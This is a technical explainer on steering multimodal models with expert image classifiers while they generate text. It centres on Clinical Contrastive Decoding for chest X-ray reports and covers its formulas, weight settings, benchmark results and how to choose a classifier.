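# Steering a general-purpose multimodal model with a specialist classifier during text generation, and how to set the guidance weights

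## How a classifier can influence a model's next word

Classifier guidance is a way to correct a text-writing model while it writes, without retraining it. A large multimodal model (the base model) takes an image and a written prompt and writes about the image. A second, much smaller model (the expert classifier) takes the same image and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "pleural effusion". Software uses those probabilities to adjust the base model's scores for its next word. The guidance weight, w, sets the size of the adjustments, and at w = 0 the base model writes as it would alone. The usual aim is to reduce hallucinations, which are statements that the image does not support.

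The fullest studies of what happens as the guidance weight rises concern chest X-ray reports, written by models with about seven billion parameters that had already been adapted to medicine. *CCD* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, Clinical Contrastive Decoding, at a range of weights and explicitly excluded general-domain models. The numbers from these studies may not carry over to the largest general-purpose models, so any results from general-domain systems matter.

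### From an image to a word

A typical multimodal model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a small connecting network converts these into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes the converted vectors and the prompt as one sequence. The language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

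$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text.

A model can pick its next token in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after some adjustment to the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and a temperature setting makes the distribution flatter or sharper. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, notes that greedy decoding can miss a good sentence because its first word looked unlikely.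 Beam search reduces that risk by carrying several candidate sentences forward at once. Radiology models normally use greedy decoding.

Some newer models fill in many tokens in parallel over repeated passes instead of writing left to right. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) surveys these systems. Generating one token at a time was still the predominant design at the time of the survey, and the arithmetic of guidance is easiest to follow with that design.

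### What a change to a logit does

Adding b to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by e to the power b. In the simplest form of guidance, b is the guidance weight times a score from the expert classifier.

Suppose the base model gives "effusion" a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and gives some other token 60%. Adding 2.3 to the logit of "effusion" multiplies its odds by about ten, which raises its probability to roughly 34% and lowers the other token's to about 41%. Sampling is now much more likely to choose "effusion", but greedy decoding still chooses the other token because its probability is higher. Greedy decoding switches to "effusion" when b passes 2.48 (the natural logarithm of 60/5). The base model then continues from a different word, so the rest of the sentence may change too. A small increase in w can therefore leave one report unchanged but alter half of another.

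### Why the text departs from the image

A language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which. These tendencies, usually called language priors, remain when the prompt includes an image. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open general-purpose model. Given a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, the model produced the token "seven", the same token it produced without the picture.

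The same team compared the 7B version's next-token probabilities with and without the image, using yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs. They measured the gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It averaged 1.20 when the model answered correctly and 0.46 when it did not, so the image changed the probabilities much less when the model was wrong. *Revisit What You See* (2025) finds the effect at the level of single words. With the image present, objects in the picture get more probability on average than hallucinated ones, and removing the image reverses the order. But at the steps where a hallucinated object enters the caption, it has the higher probability even with the image present.

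Besides language priors, *Watch Closely* (2025) points to the vision encoder as a source of errors, because it can lose local detail before the language model starts. The prompt can also cause errors. Zhang and colleagues tried adding the "comparison" section of the original radiology report, which often refers to earlier scans the model did not have. With this section in the prompt, reports from the medical model LLaVA-Med got worse on all twelve scores in their table.

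Researchers disagree about whether hallucinated words come from generation steps with little attention to the image. Attention is the set of internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) sorted about 3,000 object words from LLaVA-1.5-7B captions by image attention. About 28% of words in the lowest-attention group were hallucinations, compared with 9–12% in the groups with more attention. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found similar attention for real and hallucinated objects in the same model's middle-to-late layers.

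Word position probably explains much of the conflict. *IKOD* (2025) found that, across eight models, hallucinated objects appear 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in a caption than real ones, and that attention to the image falls as the text gets longer. *HaloProbe* (2026) compared words at the same position and found that hallucinated words often had at least as much image attention as correct ones. The studies don't all measure attention in the same way, so this may not settle the question. If position accounts for most of the effect, low attention is an unreliable sign of hallucination, and the case for using a separate reading of the image is stronger.

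### Why a small classifier may do better

An expert classifier is trained only to judge whether each label fits an image, so it is plausibly more accurate on those labels than a multimodal model, which must also generate text. There is decent evidence that classifiers are more accurate than medical multimodal models of moderate size, but less evidence that they are more accurate than the strongest general-purpose ones.

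A result from Ren and colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems for the common argument that the base model's own vision encoder already holds the right answer. They took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong and tested its encoder alone. The encoder, CLIP, scores how well a picture matches a caption, and it was right about the object 83% of the time. If "present" is the positive class, as is usual for this test, their precision of 83.7% and recall of 98.3% imply that the object was there in about 82% of the cases, so answering "yes" every time would have been almost as accurate.

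In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 14 open medical multimodal models on three image classification tasks and found that the models struggled to match even the average of traditional image classifiers. For two of the models, they then trained the vision encoder alone to classify images. On children's chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia", accuracy rose from 73.7% to 88.3% for ShizhenGPT-7B-VL and from 70.0% to 85.2% for MedGemma-1.5-4B. The encoder and the data were the same, so accuracy probably rose because training a model to produce text yields image features that separate the classes less well. On CT scans for COVID-19, however, ShizhenGPT's encoder scored 81.3%, no better than the full model.

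*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, an audit by Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), provides similar evidence. One of the models tested, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question about a finding, whatever the X-ray showed. On questions that require the image, the best multimodal model reached a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, where 50% is chance. A simple logistic regression classifier on fixed image features reached 66.0% on the subset it could answer, and beat every multimodal model on the same questions. Its accuracy was still far from perfect, which matters if its output will overrule another model's.

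The evidence on everyday photographs is less settled. *CARPE* (2026) cites evidence that multimodal models do significantly worse than their own CLIP encoder on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. But *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) points out that published conclusions conflict and depend on how the test maps a model's free-text answers to labels.

Large commercial models are also catching up with dedicated classifiers on X-rays, though unevenly. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models in March and April 2026. It reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with the finding gets a higher score than one without it. The AUCs below compare the best model, GPT-5.4, with CheXNeXt, an older dedicated classifier whose figures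 the paper quotes.

| Finding | GPT-5.4 (AUC) | CheXNeXt (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.859 | 0.831 |
| Pulmonary edema | 0.836 | 0.924 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.883 | 0.901 |

The two systems saw different images with different reference labels, so small gaps between their results mean little. GPT-5.4's yes-or-no answers were much worse than its AUC suggests, and it flagged only 4.3% of the edema cases. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* found a similar spread among late-2025 models. Gemini 3 Pro made real use of the images, while GPT-5.1 gained no significant benefit from them. Whether a specialist beats a given base model has to be checked for each finding, and this can change with the next release.

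### A short history

By 2017 and 2018, before multimodal chatbots, researchers were using keyword or classifier scores to adjust a language model's word choices, which often made the text somewhat less fluent. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) attached small classifiers for topic and sentiment to GPT-2, a text-only model. At every step, their method (PPLM) shifted GPT-2's internal state in the direction that raised the classifier's score. A strength of zero left the model unchanged, and a user could raise the strength until the text began to suffer. Alone, this shift soon produced unrealistic text, so they added terms that kept the output close to what GPT-2 would have written without it. GeDi (2020) scored candidate next tokens with a small language model that could write both with and without the desired attribute. FUDGE, from around the same time,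 used a classifier that works on unfinished text.

PPLM borrowed its approach from image generation, where a 2017 system had combined a general image generator with a separate classifier to produce pictures of a chosen kind. Diffusion image generators later adopted classifier guidance with an adjustable scale, and then classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate classifier. More recently, vision models have been used to guide text about images. CLIP-guided decoding steers a multimodal model by how well the text matches the picture, and MARINE adds information about the objects in the image during decoding. Clinical Contrastive Decoding applied the idea to radiology in 2025. The early PPLM experiments used a text-only GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, so their guidance weights are not a sound basis for choosing weights for a current model.

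### How studies measure the effect

Most evidence on guidance weights consists of changes in a few scores. Lexical metrics measure how closely a report's wording matches a reference text, and clinical metrics measure whether the report contains the right findings.

| Score | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Longest sequence of words, in order, that the output shares with the reference | Higher |
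| BLEU | Share of the output's short word sequences (here up to four words) that occur in the reference, with a penalty for short outputs | Higher |
| BERTScore | Similarity of the two texts' words as a language model represents them in context | Higher |
| RadGraph-F1 | Overlap in clinical entities, such as body parts and observations, and the relations between them | Higher |
| CheXbert-F1 | Agreement on 14 chest conditions, or on the five most common, which an automatic labeler extracts from both reports | Higher |
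| Perplexity | How improbable a language model finds the text, averaged per token | Lower |
| CHAIR | Share of the objects in a caption that are not in the image, or share of captions with at least one such object | Lower |
| POPE | Accuracy and F1 on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image | Higher |

ROUGE-L measures lexical overlap with a reference, which is different from fluency. If the reference is "No pleural effusion is seen," the output "Pleural effusion is seen" scores 0.89, although it states the opposite. "The pleural spaces are clear" is correct and fluent but scores 0.20. A fall in ROUGE-L at a high weight might mean broken sentences, or just extra findings that the reference left out. Perplexity is closer to a measure of fluency, but bland or repetitive text can score well on it, and Dathathri and colleagues had people rate fluency as well. The radiology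 studies mostly rely on overlap, so their claims about fluency are based on an imperfect measure.

The main dataset is MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 imaging studies, with radiologists' free-text reports. Zhang and colleagues tested on 2,461 of those studies. They gave the model one frontal image per study and scored only the "findings" section of the report.

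## One complete method, from chest X-ray to report

Clinical Contrastive Decoding (CCD) uses the classifier's scores to add a short list of likely findings to the prompt and to raise or lower the logits of the words that name those findings. Each change has its own weight, and a third number limits how much the logits can change.

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on MAIRA-2, which they describe as the top open-source model on ReXrank, a public leaderboard for X-ray report generation. MAIRA-2 joins a radiology vision encoder to the language model Vicuna-7B.

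### Scoring the X-ray

The expert classifier first gives the image a score s between 0 and 1 for each of 14 labels. The labels come from CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays, and include cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion. The scores depend only on the image, so they stay the same for the whole report.

The default expert is a DenseNet, a common type of image-classification network, from the open-source library described in *TorchXRayVision* (2021). For each finding, the library's developers found the threshold on the raw output that best separated positive from negative images, and rescaled the output so that this threshold became 0.5. If the threshold is 0.1, a raw output of 0.1 becomes 0.5 and a raw output of 0.55 becomes 0.75. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that three in four such patients have the finding, although CCD's formula uses the score as a probability.

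The paper is inconsistent about the classifier's training data, naming MIMIC-CXR in the main text and CheXpert in the appendix. The code that Zhang and colleagues released loads the CheXpert version by default, so they probably used that one. The difference matters because the main test images come from MIMIC-CXR, and a classifier trained on X-rays from the same hospital would probably be more accurate on those images than on X-rays from elsewhere.

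### Adding the findings to the prompt

The software lists every label that scores above 0.5 in an anchor prompt, such as "Attention to the following clinical instructions: Atelectasis, Cardiomegaly", and adds it to the end of the normal prompt. The base model then predicts each token twice, once with the anchor prompt and once without it. Both predictions use the same image and the same text generated so far.

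Extra clinical text in the prompt can itself cause hallucinations, as the tests with LLaVA-Med showed, so CCD does not rely on the anchored prediction alone. It takes a weighted average of the two sets of log-probabilities:

$$m_i = (1-\alpha)\log p_i + \alpha \log q_i$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ without and with the anchor prompt, and α is the prompt-mixing weight. At α = 0 the anchor prompt has no effect, and at α = 1 only the anchored prediction is used. The default of 0.5 takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one.

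A geometric mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. If a token has a probability of 0.40 in one prediction and 0.001 in the other, the geometric mean is 0.02, while an ordinary average would be about 0.20. A token therefore needs a reasonable probability under both prompts to do well. (The word "contrastive" in the method's name is a little misleading. Contrastive decoding normally subtracts one set of log-probabilities from another, but CCD gives both a positive weight.)

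The anchor prompt leaves out the classifier's scores, so a label that scores 0.51 looks the same as one that scores 0.99. It also doesn't indicate when a finding is absent. The change to the logits uses the scores themselves.

### Adjusting the words for each finding

For each label, the software converts the score into log-odds and limits the result:

$$b = \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{s}{1-s},\; -\log\gamma,\; +\log\gamma\right)$$

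A score of 0.5 gives a bias of zero. Higher scores make the label's tokens more likely, and lower scores make them less likely. The bias cap, γ, is 10 by default, so the bias stops growing once the score rises above 10/11 (about 0.91) and stops falling once the score drops below 1/11 (about 0.09). Without the cap, a score of 0.999 would give odds of 999 to 1, and a single overconfident score from the classifier could force a word into the report.

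Zhang and colleagues considered caps of 2, 5 and 10, taken from clinical practice, where likelihood ratios of those sizes count as weak, moderate and strong evidence for a diagnosis. The analogy is loose, because a likelihood ratio measures how far a test result should shift the odds of disease, whereas s/(1−s) is supposed to be the odds after the shift. The two are equal only when the odds were even beforehand. If a finding starts at odds of 1 to 99 and the image provides evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the resulting odds are only about 1 to 10. If the classifier reported this probability accurately, CCD would push the word down, even though the image made the finding more likely. The library's rescaling reduces this problem by placing 0.5 at the decision threshold instead of at even odds.

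The software adds b to the logits of the label's tokens. This is harder than it sounds, because a finding's name may span several tokens and "no effusion" contains the same word as "effusion". Finally, CCD combines two versions of the scores:

$$z_i = (1-\beta)\,F(m)_i + \beta\,(m_i + b_i)$$

F stands for the standard decoding filters, such as a repetition penalty or top-k sampling. The bias $b_i$ is zero for tokens that don't belong to a label. The bias weight β is 0.5 by default.

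### A simpler form of the formula

Suppose the filters are off, so that F(m) is just m. Then

$$z_i = (1-\beta)m_i + \beta(m_i + b_i) = m_i + \beta b_i$$

The final logit is the mixed logit plus β times the capped bias. β serves as the guidance weight w for the classifier's scores.

Since b is never larger than log γ, the bias can multiply a token's odds by at most γ to the power β, which at the defaults is the square root of 10, or about 3.16. A low score can divide the odds by the same amount.

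| Classifier score | Odds, s/(1−s) | Odds after the cap (γ = 10) | Multiplier at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.53 |
| 0.90 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 99.00 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

These multipliers can raise a word's probability from 1% to only about 3%, so under greedy decoding the bias mostly affects the choice between words that already had similar probabilities.

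The limit of 3.16 applies only to a label's token compared with words that have no bias of their own. If one finding has a very high score and another a very low one, the ratio between their tokens' probabilities can change by a factor of up to ten (γ to the power 2β). The formula also doesn't limit the anchor prompt's effect on the probabilities, which depends on how much the prompt shifts the base model's output.

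### What the filters change

CCD applies the filters to only one of the two terms in the full formula. The effect depends on the type of filter.

Top-k and top-p sampling remove a token by setting its logit to minus infinity. Averaging minus infinity with any finite number still gives minus infinity, so the token stays out whenever β is below 1, however high the classifier's score. This acts as a plausibility constraint, because the classifier can promote only words that were already fairly likely after mixing. (Zhang and colleagues use "diagnostic plausibility constraint" for something different, the cap γ.) At β = 1, the formula multiplies minus infinity by zero, which is undefined, so software has to handle that case separately.

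Temperature and repetition penalties have a weaker effect in CCD than their values suggest, because they change a token's score without removing the token, and averaging keeps only part of that change. With β = 0.5, a temperature of 0.9 acts on the mixed logits like a temperature of about 0.95.

None of this matters much under greedy decoding, the usual choice for radiology models, because the sampling filters are off and the simple formula is exact unless a repetition or length rule is active. But the example in Zhang and colleagues' documentation sets a temperature of 0.9, top-p of 0.9 and top-k of 50, so anyone who copies it will be using the filters.

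### An example with three words

Suppose a report so far reads "There is a left-sided", and the next token is "effusion", "opacity" or some other word. The classifier scored pleural effusion at 0.9, so the anchor prompt includes that finding. The probabilities are invented, but the arithmetic is CCD's at its default settings.

| Stage | "effusion" | "opacity" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
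| Anchor prompt added | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| After mixing (α = 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| After the bias (β = 0.5, γ = 10) | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The geometric means of the first two rows are 0.300, 0.418 and 0.245. They add up to 0.963, and dividing each by that total gives the third row. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9, which is under the cap of 10. With β = 0.5 the multiplier is the square root of 9, so the odds of "effusion" triple. Rescaling gives the last row. (Rows may not add up to exactly one because of rounding.)

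Greedy decoding would choose "opacity" both from the normal prompt and after mixing. Only the bias changes the choice, and it would do so for any effusion score above about 0.66, where the multiplier is large enough to close the gap between 0.31 and 0.43. With a score of 0.6, the classifier would have detected the effusion and the anchor prompt would have listed it, but the next word would still be "opacity".

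The example gives "opacity" no bias, but lung opacity is also on the CheXpert list. If it also scored 0.9 and the mixed probabilities were unchanged, both words would get the same multiplier and "opacity" would stay ahead. The bias helps choose between two findings only when their scores differ.

A low score has the opposite effect. Suppose the classifier had scored effusion at 0.1. The anchor prompt would not mention it, and if the rest of the anchor prompt made no difference, "effusion" would start from a probability of 0.20. The bias would divide its odds by three, lowering the probability to about 0.08.

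### Results with MAIRA-2

Zhang and colleagues compared MAIRA-2 under greedy decoding with MAIRA-2 plus CCD on three public datasets, using the default weights throughout. Each cell below shows the score without CCD, then with it, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Test cases | ROUGE-L | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert-F1, five findings | CheXbert-F1, 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 2,461 | 19.57 → 20.70 | 16.23 → 19.01 | 16.14 → 27.05 | 10.57 → 16.02 |
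| IU-Xray | 3,307 | 18.50 → 20.77 | 16.52 → 21.12 | 4.02 → 19.96 | 24.14 → 28.23 |
| CheXpert Plus | 72 | 18.07 → 18.59 | 14.27 → 14.89 | 13.54 → 14.76 | 8.39 → 9.75 |

All nine of the paper's scores, including the lexical ones, rose on all three datasets. The often-quoted 17% improvement in RadGraph-F1 is the relative gain on MIMIC-CXR, where the absolute gain is 2.78 points. The version that Zhang and colleagues published in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026 gives the same figure in its abstract.

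The IU-Xray result is good evidence that the gain isn't limited to one hospital's images. RadGraph-F1 rose by 4.6 points there, more than on MIMIC-CXR. The CheXpert Plus result is much weaker evidence because it covers only 72 images, so a handful of reports could account for its 0.62-point gain. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

CheXbert-F1 favors this method because it counts the labels that CCD pushes into the report. RadGraph-F1 covers a wider range of clinical statements, so its smaller gain is more informative. Most of that gain appears to come from the anchor prompt, since RadGraph-F1 already reaches 18.78 with β set to zero. The bias contributes more to CheXbert-F1 on the five findings, raising it from 21.02 to 27.05.

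MAIRA-2's starting scores are also surprisingly low. Two other report-writing models of about the same size, LLaVA-Rad and Libra, start at 58 and 59 on the five-finding score and gain less than one point from CCD. One likely reason for MAIRA-2's low scores is that its developers built it to use sections of the clinical record and earlier reports, while this test provided only one frontal image. If so, part of its large gain comes from making up for missing input, and a user who can supply that input should expect a smaller gain.

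Zhang and colleagues also tested CCD on short questions about X-rays, using LLaVA-Med and 78,124 question-image pairs. Overall recall, the share of correct labels that appeared in the answers, rose from 26.17% to 29.12%. The reported F1 rose from 41.49 to 45.11, but this adds no evidence because F1 depends only on recall here. The scoring did not penalize wrong extra labels, which fixed precision at 100%, so an answer that listed every possible finding would get a perfect score. The test therefore shows that CCD led the model to name more of the correct labels, but not whether it also named more wrong ones.

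No radiologist reviewed any of the outputs, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. All the results come from automatic scores.

### Comparison with other decoding methods

The same study tested eleven other methods that change how a model generates text without retraining it. Most of them come from work on everyday photographs and try to make the model rely more on the image. VCD, for example, compares the model's predictions for the real image and a distorted copy. M3ID increases the image's influence on each token, while VTI and VISTA shift the model's internal activations. These are some of the results for MAIRA-2 on MIMIC-CXR:

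| Method | ROUGE-L | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert-F1, five findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 19.57 | 16.23 | 16.14 |
| VCD | 19.47 | 15.90 | 19.17 |
| M3ID | 14.45 | 11.85 | 22.34 |
| VTI | 19.21 | 16.42 | 12.13 |
| VISTA | 10.98 | 6.43 | 26.28 |
| MARINE | 18.88 | 14.59 | 8.37 |
| CCD | 20.70 | 19.01 | 27.05 |

Apart from CCD, VTI had the highest RadGraph-F1, only 0.19 points above greedy decoding. VISTA nearly matched CCD on CheXbert-F1 for the five findings, but its RadGraph-F1 fell by more than half and its ROUGE-L by almost as much, so relying on CheXbert-F1 alone would make it look successful.

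The comparison favors CCD in a few ways. CCD uses a second model's reading of the X-ray, while most of the other methods use only the base model. Zhang and colleagues ran the other methods with the settings from each method's original paper, without retuning them for X-rays. They justified CCD's defaults with tests using MAIRA-2 and MIMIC-CXR, and the default scores in those tests are identical to the headline results. This suggests they checked the weights on the same images as the main comparison. The IU-Xray gain is more convincing in this respect, because they kept the same weights for that dataset.

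MARINE is the method in the table most similar to CCD, since it also guides the model with information about what the image contains. Its poor result is only weak evidence against that approach, because in this test MARINE received the correct names of structures such as the lungs, the heart and the pleural cavity. Nearly every chest X-ray shows these, so the names gave the model almost no information about disease. A fairer test would have given MARINE the same 14 scores that CCD received.

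### Cost and requirements

CCD takes about 1.45 times as long as greedy decoding, averaged over tests on two consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. It makes two predictions per token, but the time less than doubles, probably because a graphics card can process both prompts together and the classifier runs only once per image.

The software needs the base model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every step, so it cannot be used with models available only through an interface that returns finished text, including many of the strongest ones. Because of this requirement, and because only the 7B version of MAIRA-2 was public, Zhang and colleagues could not test whether a larger version would gain as much.

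Rerunning the method with the current code may give somewhat different numbers. In October 2025 Zhang and colleagues added a classifier that distinguishes frontal from side views, and their documentation describes it as part of the default DenseNet setup. They also warn that the adapted copies of the base models are for demonstration, and that an accurate evaluation needs the original weights and prompt format.

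## Choosing the classifier and allowing for its mistakes

Guidance passes on a classifier's errors to the text as readily as its correct findings. Before using a classifier as the expert, it makes sense to check whether it beats the base model on the labels that matter, whether those labels cover what the text must say, whether it stays accurate on images from other sites, and whether its errors differ from the base model's.

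### Comparing the classifier with the base model's own text

This check needs labeled images that neither model trained on.

1. Run the base model with the normal prompt and no guidance, and keep the full text.
2. Convert each text into labels with an automatic labeler such as CheXbert, counting a finding as absent if the text doesn't mention it.
3. Run the classifier on the same images and count a finding as present if its score passes the threshold that guidance will use (0.5 in CCD).
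4. Compare both sets of labels with the same reference labels, one finding at a time.

The text yields only "present" or "absent", so it has no AUC to compare with the classifier's. A fair alternative is to adjust the classifier's threshold until it produces as many false alarms as the text, then compare how many true findings each detects.

*CheXthought* (2026) scored free text in much this way. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open general-purpose model, interpreted 600 chest X-rays, half of them normal, and text-matching rules extracted the findings. The model was right on 76.3% of the normal images but only 4.3% of the abnormal ones. The rules may have missed some unusual phrasings, but a gap that large suggests the model rarely named the disease. Almost any decent classifier would pass the check against this model.

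The choice of score can also change which classifier looks better. In *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.68 on 2,000 images, half of which showed a collapsed lung. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. GPT-4o had a lower F1 (0.61) but higher accuracy (64% against 58%). A model that ranks cases better can also make worse yes-or-no decisions. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B ranked findings on CT scans better than a rival model (AUC 0.668 against 0.615). Its yes-or-no accuracy was lower (27.7% against 53.5%) because it answered "yes" to 88% of the questions.

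A harder problem is that the source of the reference labels can change which classifier looks best. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label 650 X-rays from a Cambridge hospital without seeing the reports, and label the reports without seeing the X-rays. Of the 165 images labeled positive for atelectasis (partial lung collapse), 123 had reports that were not labeled positive. Consolidation showed the opposite mismatch, with 93 of the 148 positive reports belonging to images that were not labeled positive. The classifier with the highest AUC for consolidation against the image labels ranked 13th against the report labels.

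If the aim is to reproduce what radiologists write, report labels are the better reference. They should come from the same report section that the base model writes, because labels from the findings and impression sections of the same MIMIC-CXR report often disagreed. If the aim is to remove statements that the image doesn't support, image labels are closer to the target.

Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison for CCD's classifier, but their results with different base models are a rough substitute. On MIMIC-CXR, CCD raises LLaVA-Med's CheXbert-F1 on the five common findings from 25.78 to 42.30. LLaVA-Rad starts much higher and gains almost nothing, probably because its reports already include most of the findings the classifier can detect. On IU-Xray, however, LLaVA-Rad's RadGraph-F1 rises from 22.42 to 31.73 while its five-finding score barely changes, so better detection of those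 findings is unlikely to explain the gain.

### Where specialists still lead

The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 mostly favor dedicated classifiers, but the size of the lead varies a lot with the finding and the model they are compared with. The older classifier CheXNeXt clearly outperformed GPT-5.4 on only one of the three findings compared earlier, edema. The lead over current open models is modest. The simple classifier that Lotfinia and colleagues tested beat each multimodal model by at least 3.2 percentage points in balanced accuracy on shared questions. The strongest of those models, Gemma-4-26B, is general-purpose rather than medical. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the best system scored 73%, well below the two radiologists, who scored 86% and 82%.

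Medical models that generate text seem to be further behind. *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (2025) reports an average AUC over the CheXpert labels of 0.628 for its model, DiagCoT, and 0.627 for a competitor, CheXagent-2-3b. DiagCoT reached 0.71 on edema, 0.65 on atelectasis and 0.58 on fracture. The DenseNet in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) did better on all three. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two papers used different images and an AUC based on yes-or-no text would understate what a model can detect.

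The same paper has results for BiomedCLIP, a model trained to match biomedical images of many kinds with text:

| Finding | Trained DenseNet (AUC) | BiomedCLIP (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Edema | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Atelectasis | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Fracture | 0.68 | 0.50 |

BiomedCLIP is small and scores each label, so it would fit easily into CCD, but it did no better than chance on atelectasis and fracture. A medical model that produces scores is therefore not necessarily a good expert. Even the DenseNet was weak on fractures, so there is a decent case for leaving that label out of the guidance.

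In *HalluCXR* (2026), BiomedCLIP had a lower hallucination rate (61.9%) than GPT-5.1 (71.1%) or Gemini 3 Flash (71.2%), but this is weak evidence about which model reads the image best. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote answers of more than a thousand characters on average, which gave them many more chances to be wrong.

In *ReXVQA* (2025), by contrast, the medical multimodal model MedGemma beat the best of three radiologists, who scored 77.27%, on 200 sampled cases. It is hard to know how much of such a score comes from the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found that a text-only version of MedGemma, given no X-rays, still scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present.

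The gap may be larger outside chest X-rays. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 detected malignancy with 52.8% accuracy in one set of mammograms, and quotes 82.3% for the specialist Mammo-CLIP. The test protocols differed, and newer general-purpose models may have narrowed the gap.

### Whether the labels cover what the text must say

Even an accurate classifier may lack information relevant to a given sentence. In CCD's question-answering test, F1 rose overall, but not for every type of question.

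| Question type | LLaVA-Med (F1) | With CCD (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a finding | 77.72 | 80.91 |
| Severity level | 3.84 | 3.92 |
| Location | 10.73 | 10.23 |
| Type | 10.64 | 10.14 |

The question "Is there an effusion?" matches one of the classifier's 14 labels. No label gives the side of the chest or the kind of opacity, so on questions about these details the guidance can only make the names of common findings more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that the correct words often scored lower than more generic terms, which they attribute to the anchor prompt.

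They then lowered the prompt-mixing weight α from 0.5 to 0.3 and showed one example from each category. When asked where a flattened diaphragm was, the model answered "on the right side of the chest X-ray" at 0.5 and gave the location as the right hemithorax, the term in the reference answer, at 0.3. When asked about a type of aspiration, it explained what a chest X-ray is at 0.5 and answered that the aspiration was right-sided at 0.3. The answers at 0.3 are more specific, but two chosen examples don't show that this setting is better for either category as a whole.

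Questions about the X-ray view improved slightly, with recall rising from 24.95% to 26.04%, although no label describes the view. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the classifier's findings point to a frontal rather than a side view, but this can't be the whole explanation because the dataset contains only frontal views, taken either from front to back or from back to front. Front-to-back images mostly come from portable machines used for sicker patients, so signs of disease may have made the model more likely to give that answer, which would improve its guesses without improving its ability to recognize the view.

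Reducing the number of labels also has a drawback. When Zhang and colleagues cut the classifier's output for MAIRA-2 from 14 labels to the five most common, CheXbert-F1 on all 14 fell from 16.02 to 14.34. RadGraph-F1 rose slightly, from 19.01 to 19.27, and so did ROUGE-L. A short list is therefore reasonable if the report only needs to get the common findings right, but the classifier then gives no guidance on rarer ones.

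The list can also grow. Zhang and colleagues' released code now includes an expert for 13 types of medical device, and they invite contributions on location, size and shape. Adding a label helps only if the classifier learned it. Fytas and colleagues found that three of their classifiers gave uninformative scores for lung opacity because the training data had no such label. In CCD, a constant score of 0.5 would do no harm, but a constant 0.7 would put the finding in every anchor prompt and raise its odds in every report.

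### Swapping one expert for another

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the DenseNet with MedSigLIP, a medical model that compares images with written descriptions. For each finding, MedSigLIP scores the image against two phrases, one describing an X-ray with the finding and one describing an X-ray without it, and the software turns the two scores into a probability. Adding a label requires only a new pair of phrases.

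| Expert | ROUGE-L | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert-F1, five findings | CheXbert-F1, 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, 14 labels | 20.70 | 19.01 | 27.05 | 16.02 |
| DenseNet, five labels | 20.98 | 19.27 | 26.78 | 14.34 |
| MedSigLIP | 20.92 | 19.32 | 27.42 | 16.59 |

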